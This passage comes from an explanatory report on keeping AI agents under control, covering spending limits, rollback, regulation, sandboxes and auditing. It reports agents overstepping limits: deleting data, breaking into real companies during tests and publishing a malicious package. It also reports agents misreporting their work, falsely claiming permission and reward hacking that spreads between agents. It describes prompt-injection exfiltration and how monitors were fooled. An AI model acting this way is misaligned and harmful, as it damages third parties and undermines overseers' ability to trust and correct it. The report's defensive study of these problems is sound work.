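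By this formula, the agent could also pay $1,000 if it were 99.5% sure, but the shop would struggle to check that figure. By the reasoning used earlier for Microsoft's detectors, the shop would need to see about 600 refunds in a row without a mistake, compared with about 120 to support a claim of 97.5%. A fixed limit is therefore a sensible addition, since it removes the need to trust the agent's confidence where an error would cost the most. Armesto and Kolb include one in their own example, in which a travel agent may rebook a flight alone only if it is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive.

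With a $200 limit, the refund agent pays small, clear claims, asks about doubtful ones and passes every larger claim to a person. Ordinary software can check many of the conditions without an estimate. The payment system can confirm that the order exists and hasn't already been refunded, that the refund is no larger than the price, and that the money is going back to the original card. The model then has to judge only the remaining conditions, such as whether the customer's complaint is a valid reason for a refund.

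A limit on each refund does not limit the total. An agent that handles 300 requests a day could pay out $60,000 without any refund exceeding $200. Armesto and Kolb add a separate condition for sequences of actions, because steps that are each allowed may be unacceptable together. A company might let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. The shop could limit refunds to $200 per customer per month and $5,000 a day overall.

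Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combined actions one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. Timing is part of the difficulty. Suppose the shop has already refunded $4,900 today and twenty agents check the total at the same moment. Each finds that it can still refund $100, and together they bring the total to $6,900. To prevent this, the payment system has to reserve money for one refund before it checks the next. This is straightforward within one shop but much harder when agents act through several companies' services.

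The refund agent is also exposed to prompt injection, because every customer can write to it. A customer whose $180 parcel arrived safely might add a line saying the warehouse has confirmed its loss. If the agent accepts this, it issues a wrongful refund that passes all the payment system's checks. The shop can prevent this by requiring the carrier's tracking record as evidence, since the customer cannot edit it. But if the customer says a shirt arrived torn, there may be no independent record to check, in which case the limits cap the loss but don't prevent it.

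### What undo can and cannot repair

A company can set a looser envelope if it can easily reverse mistakes. Undo systems either save a copy before an action or record enough about the action to reverse it. Replit's rollback recovered a whole database after a single command had emptied it, because the saved state survived the command. Backups are of little use if an agent can delete them along with the database.

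The Replit case was not unique. A few days later, according to Vanlightly, Google's Gemini CLI coding agent deleted another user's files.

Restoring a backup also discards any changes made since the backup. If a shop takes 20 orders an hour and copies its database at midnight, restoring that copy at 6 p.m. loses 360 orders unless another record of them exists. The person restoring the data can also make a mistake, such as choosing the wrong backup. Replit requires users to type "restore" before it replaces a live database. It keeps the replaced data, but users need help from its support staff to recover it.

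A rollback can cause new errors when an agent has acted outside the restored system. Suppose the refund agent paid 50 customers this morning and the shop then restores last night's database. The restored records show those 50 requests as unpaid, so the agent may pay them again. The shop can avoid this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment company reject any number it has already processed.

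Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. For a product return, one command could correct the stock count and the refund record together, keeping them consistent.

A short delay helps with irreversible actions. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before sending it to the bank. Customers would hardly notice, since card refunds often take days. Staff could cancel a whole batch if they found a fault in time. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days before deleting it permanently. Armesto and Kolb suggest replacing a final action with a provisional one, such as drafting a message without sending it or reserving a ticket without buying it.

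In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that stopping an agent and rolling back its actions will be enough. An automatic emergency switch needs a trigger, but people may not foresee which events should set it off when an agent works in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

The objection about triggers is weaker where harm adds up gradually. A daily spending limit stops the refund agent whether the cause is fraud, a faulty update or a misread policy, so nobody has to predict which. But no similar limit helps when a single email leaks a secret. A person with a stop button doesn't need a predefined trigger either, but has to notice the problem in time. A stop button would probably not have saved Lemkin's data, which a single command deleted at 4:26 a.m.

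The objection about safe states is harder to answer. An agent can't undo a mistaken offer to a supplier the way it can restore an earlier version of a database, because the supplier will remember the offer. Even stopping at the wrong moment can do harm. An agent that stops after charging a customer but before placing the order leaves the customer worse off than if it had finished. The designer has to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop and what it must complete first.

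### Who writes the rules

At Replit, the user wrote the freeze and the company decided what the agent could technically do, but nothing connected the two decisions. Surapani and colleagues propose connecting them through a chain of authority from the user and the company operating the agent to the agent, then to any helper agents it starts, and finally to the tools. Each link can pass on only the authority it has. If the shop allows refunds up to $200 and an employee sets a limit of $50 for one job, a helper agent on that job can pay at most $50.

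Somebody still has to write the detailed rules, and rules written by a model can miss hazards. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec. Its rules for household robots caught 71% of the hazards, and 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. Its rules for code identified 87% of the risky cases, and its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. The rules used in the main tests had prevented every violation in the robot and driving tasks. Newer models would probably write better rules, but a company can't tell how many hazards a set of rules misses without testing them. As with intrusion alarms, the share of flagged actions that are hazardous would probably be much lower than 96% in ordinary use, where hazards are rarer.

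### Who answers for mistakes

A company cannot easily pass responsibility to the agent, whoever writes the rules. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent, a third uses it and the agent acts through a fourth company's service.

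Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of this. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type. Even then, Article 14 will not cover many agents, because the Act has no separate category for them and classifies systems mainly by their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a customer service agent that pays refunds generally is not, unless it contributes to decisions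 about credit or insurance. The customer service agent must still meet transparency and data protection rules.

Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap between the companies that build high-risk systems and those that use them. The builder must design oversight measures or specify them for the user. The user must assign competent people to oversee the system, must monitor it, and must suspend it when certain risks arise, but has no clear duty to carry out every measure the builder specifies. Gardhouse and colleagues find that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behavior as it happens and reverse its actions, which is often untrue for the reasons above.

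Singapore's approach fits open-ended agents better, although it is guidance and not binding law. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything else the user reserves. Because these categories depend on the action, they would cover both a refund agent and a recruitment agent. The agency also recommends keeping the emergency switch on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with.

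Nannini and colleagues conclude that a company building an agent should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This inventory can also serve as a first draft of the envelope. It will be short for the refund agent, but for an agent that can run any command, it can only describe broad classes of action, so the permissions will be crude.

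### Checking the law before an action runs

Blycha and colleagues argue that rules written by the company using an agent can limit what the agent reaches, but cannot by themselves settle whose legal authority it acts under. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal documents, including the legislation and court decisions in force at the time, would govern what the agent may do, and software would check each action against them. Withdrawing the registration holder's authorization would end the agent's authority to act.

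If the law changed at midnight, a refund agent under this system could apply the new rule to its next request. An auditor could see which version of the law the software had applied and who was responsible. The benefit is greatest when agents from different companies deal with each other, since neither company can rely on the other's internal rules.

Some laws are much easier to turn into checks than others. Software can calculate whether a customer returned an item within 14 days, but it can't calculate "reasonable" time in the same way, because that depends on the circumstances and on how courts have interpreted the word. Blycha and colleagues propose evaluating some clauses by fixed rules and others by their meaning. If a model judges the meaning, its misreadings become a new source of error. They acknowledge that some participants will stay outside the system and that the proposal still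 needs empirical testing.

Legal checks also have to cover blocked payments as well as approved ones, because consumer law requires shops to pay certain refunds. An envelope that blocks every unfamiliar claim will block some valid ones, so the shop needs enough staff to decide blocked claims before any legal deadline passes.

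## Do sandboxes and audits hold for general AI agents?

When permission rules are too crude to block a harmful command that nobody anticipated, a sandbox can still contain it by limiting what every command can reach. DARPA's contests used isolation for testing, but a coding agent can often do its real work inside a sandbox.

### How a coding agent's sandbox works

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, for the commands Claude Code runs. A command can change files only inside the project folder. It can reach the internet only through a separate program outside the sandbox, which checks each website against an approved list and asks the user about new ones. The same limits apply to every script or program the command starts.

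This solves much of the problem with "python3 setup.py", the command that nobody can judge without opening the file. In the sandbox, the file's code can damage the project folder, which version control can usually restore, but it can't delete the user's photos or send a password to an unknown server.

The file limit and the network limit are both necessary. With only the file limit, an agent that obeyed a planted instruction could still send out secrets it had read. With only the network limit, it could change files elsewhere on the computer and use them to get back online.

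The agent works inside the boundary without asking for approval, so people receive requests mainly when it needs to cross. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. If the twenty agents in the earlier example needed approval for every action, the same reduction would cut the reviewers needed from 60 to about ten. The 84% figure measures interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevented.

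A sandbox can also work when every reviewer has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that sent login credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Nothing looked suspicious because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

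According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in file tools and its connectors to other services run outside this sandbox, so these limits do not apply to them. A user who wants to confine them too has to run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

### Every outside service is an opening

An agent usually needs access to more than a project folder. It may need to download libraries, read bug reports and query a test database, and somebody has to set up each connection, which is why Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Each connection also tends to allow more than its purpose requires. For example, access to a code hosting site lets an agent download a library, but may also let it publish the company's own code there.

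Anthropic learned from an outsider's report that Cowork, its agent for office work, could leak data through an approved address. Cowork needs Anthropic's own servers to function, so they were on the approved list. A file with planted instructions got the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credential, and it recommends treating an approved address as permission to use every function available there.

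Anthropic could make this fix because it knew exactly which requests Cowork should send to Anthropic's service. A company whose agents use forty outside services would have to work out which requests to expect for each one, and do so again whenever a service added a feature.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. The virtual machine that confined Cowork's agent also kept out customers' security software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that adopts a stronger sandbox may therefore depend more on audits.

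### Models that reached real systems during tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw and reached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had entered real systems. Anthropic gave the fullest account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

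In each test, built by an outside contractor called Irregular, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

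In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its intended target, a fictional company. It then found and attacked a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded users' data, and in the run Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted an account. The model had recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of them exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay",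 but it then decided that the internet it was using was simulated.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the entire internet. It broke into one outside system, then stopped when it realized the system was real. This may have been luck, because the model stopped in only about 5% of Anthropic's reruns from that point.

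The oldest case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and could not complete the exercise. It tried to end the task, but a second misconfiguration kept the command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times. During the run it also entered an outsider's system, changed settings there and read one person's private information. In its written reasoning, the model almost always treated the system as part of the exercise.

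Other companies had similar incidents. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported Meta's confirmation of the breach on August 5. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

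Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so they are stronger evidence that people fail to check boundaries than that boundaries don't work. The OpenAI case is more worrying for anyone who relies on a sandbox, because the models broke through one.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and asked its partners to verify the isolation before every test. It also asked them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, with no internet connection, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the boundary.

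Prompts now have to state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think the real internet is fake.

Anthropic also built a machine reviewer that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this result doesn't show that they would catch behavior nobody has seen before.

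Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their behavior on the real internet is hard to predict.

### How late the audit was

Anthropic began its search on July 23, found three incidents the next day, notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search was quick, but the earliest incident dated from April, at least 12 weeks before. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Another incident, from January, came to light only in August, when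 Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The first search had missed the whole set of transcripts that included it.

In these cases, the models worked slowly enough for people to intervene. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 committed to its plan around action 67 of 1,881 and published the package around action 1,400. If it worked at a steady pace, people had at least seven hours to stop it. Opus 4.7 left less time, deleting the account about 95 actions after it found the real company, or half an hour to an hour and a half at a steady pace.

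Live monitoring can help people contain an agent's activity quickly. According to OpenAI, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers on July 28 by agents the institute was testing, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection. That hour does not include the time the agents had been active before the alarm.

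Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, with automated tools, after the runs had ended. A random sample was unlikely to include these incidents. The first search covered 141,006 runs, and six of them contained the three incidents. By the sampling formula given earlier, a reviewer who read 3,000 runs would have had a 12% chance of seeing any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. Even then, the reviewer would probably not have read the single run in which Mythos 5 published its package.

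The audit found the incidents too late for much of the damage to be repaired. The affected organizations could change exposed passwords and, if they still had a suitable backup, restore deleted records. But the package had already run on 15 systems and private data had already been read, which nobody could reverse. In the Mythos 5 case, PyPI's own defenses had removed the package long before Anthropic knew about it.

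### What the transcripts revealed

The audit was much better at explaining what had happened, although Anthropic's first explanation was too generous. In July it blamed the incidents mainly on operational mistakes and accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

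It changed its mind partly because an auditor can restart a model from any point in the record with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human employee. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%, so its stated belief did not determine its behavior. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live made it abandon that plan.

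Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Such experiments require the full transcript and the same version of the model, so a company that buys access to someone else's model may be unable to run them after the provider retires that version.

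### Why an agent's record is harder to judge

When security software isolates a laptop, an auditor can usually find out whether the laptop was infected. Judging whether an agent did something wrong can be harder, because it may depend on what the user wanted. In the exercises, breaking into a computer was the assigned task, but it was a crime if the computer was not a permitted target. No prompt listed the permitted targets, so an auditor could not tell from the instructions alone whether a break-in was allowed.

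The log of an attack may also look normal. Anthropic points out that if planted text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. An auditor sampling requests would miss the attack unless they also saw what the agent had read beforehand and what the user had asked for.

At the 30 seconds per request assumed earlier, going through all 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 transcript would take almost 16 hours. Reading one request in its context takes much longer than 30 seconds.

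An agent's own account of its actions can save an auditor time, but it may be false. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that the deleted database could not be recovered. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of reruns that it had permission to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model acknowledged every time that it had none. Asking a follow-up question about evidence therefore seems more useful than asking generally whether everything is in order.

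### When cheating spreads between agents

Sampling also becomes less reliable when agents copy one another's faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or it could break the rules by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

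Vaid set up 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. Each agent saw the latest work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

These rates will not apply everywhere. All the agents in the networks used the same OpenAI model, and on a second problem none of them cheated. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

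Clustering among cheating agents changes which records an auditor should read. Suppose 13 of a company's 256 agents cheat, and the agents work in 16 teams of 16. If the cheaters are scattered at random, reading the records of one whole team has a 58% chance of exposing at least one. If all 13 are in the same team, the chance falls to 6%. Reading the records of one agent from each team instead takes the same work and raises that 6% chance to 81%.

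Because cheaters cluster, an auditor who has found one can find others faster by checking the neighbors' records. At Vaid's rates, about one in every two or three of those records would reveal another cheater, compared with one in 50 elsewhere.

An exploit can also spread among agents faster than any review. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had falsely "solved" the other 34. An audit of solutions from the first 57 minutes would have found nothing wrong. A random sample of five from all 71 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one false solution.

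METR (2026), which investigated the Hugging Face attack, describes a similar case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents came across an unsanctioned message board and joined the attack. Auditors who reviewed each agent's run separately could easily have missed that the runs were connected.

### AI models as auditors

One reply is that people no longer have to read the records themselves. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each of these would need about 77 working years.

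The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is encouraging, but four incidents are a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

Models can be excellent reviewers when the rule is clear and they can see the evidence. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. People in the programming study described earlier found and fixed 39% of hidden defects, but the two tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly.

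But catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record, 34% cheated too, though it was nearly always labeled as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would help. When agents share files or notes, auditors may have to clean up what other agents can read as well as correct the original fault.

Models did worse on the long, ambiguous transcripts of the real incidents. Anthropic used three of these transcripts to test Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards.

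| Incident | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and probably missed the incident |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and treated as true the claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half of the actions. But without the reasoning, it would probably have missed the research model's incident, because the actions alone did not look harmful enough. A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raised an alarm. This would have worked on these three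 incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms.

People would still have to check those alarms. If a model wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, it would produce 9,200 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about nine months. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. In a related setting, Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so models trained on those tasks for longer than they should have.
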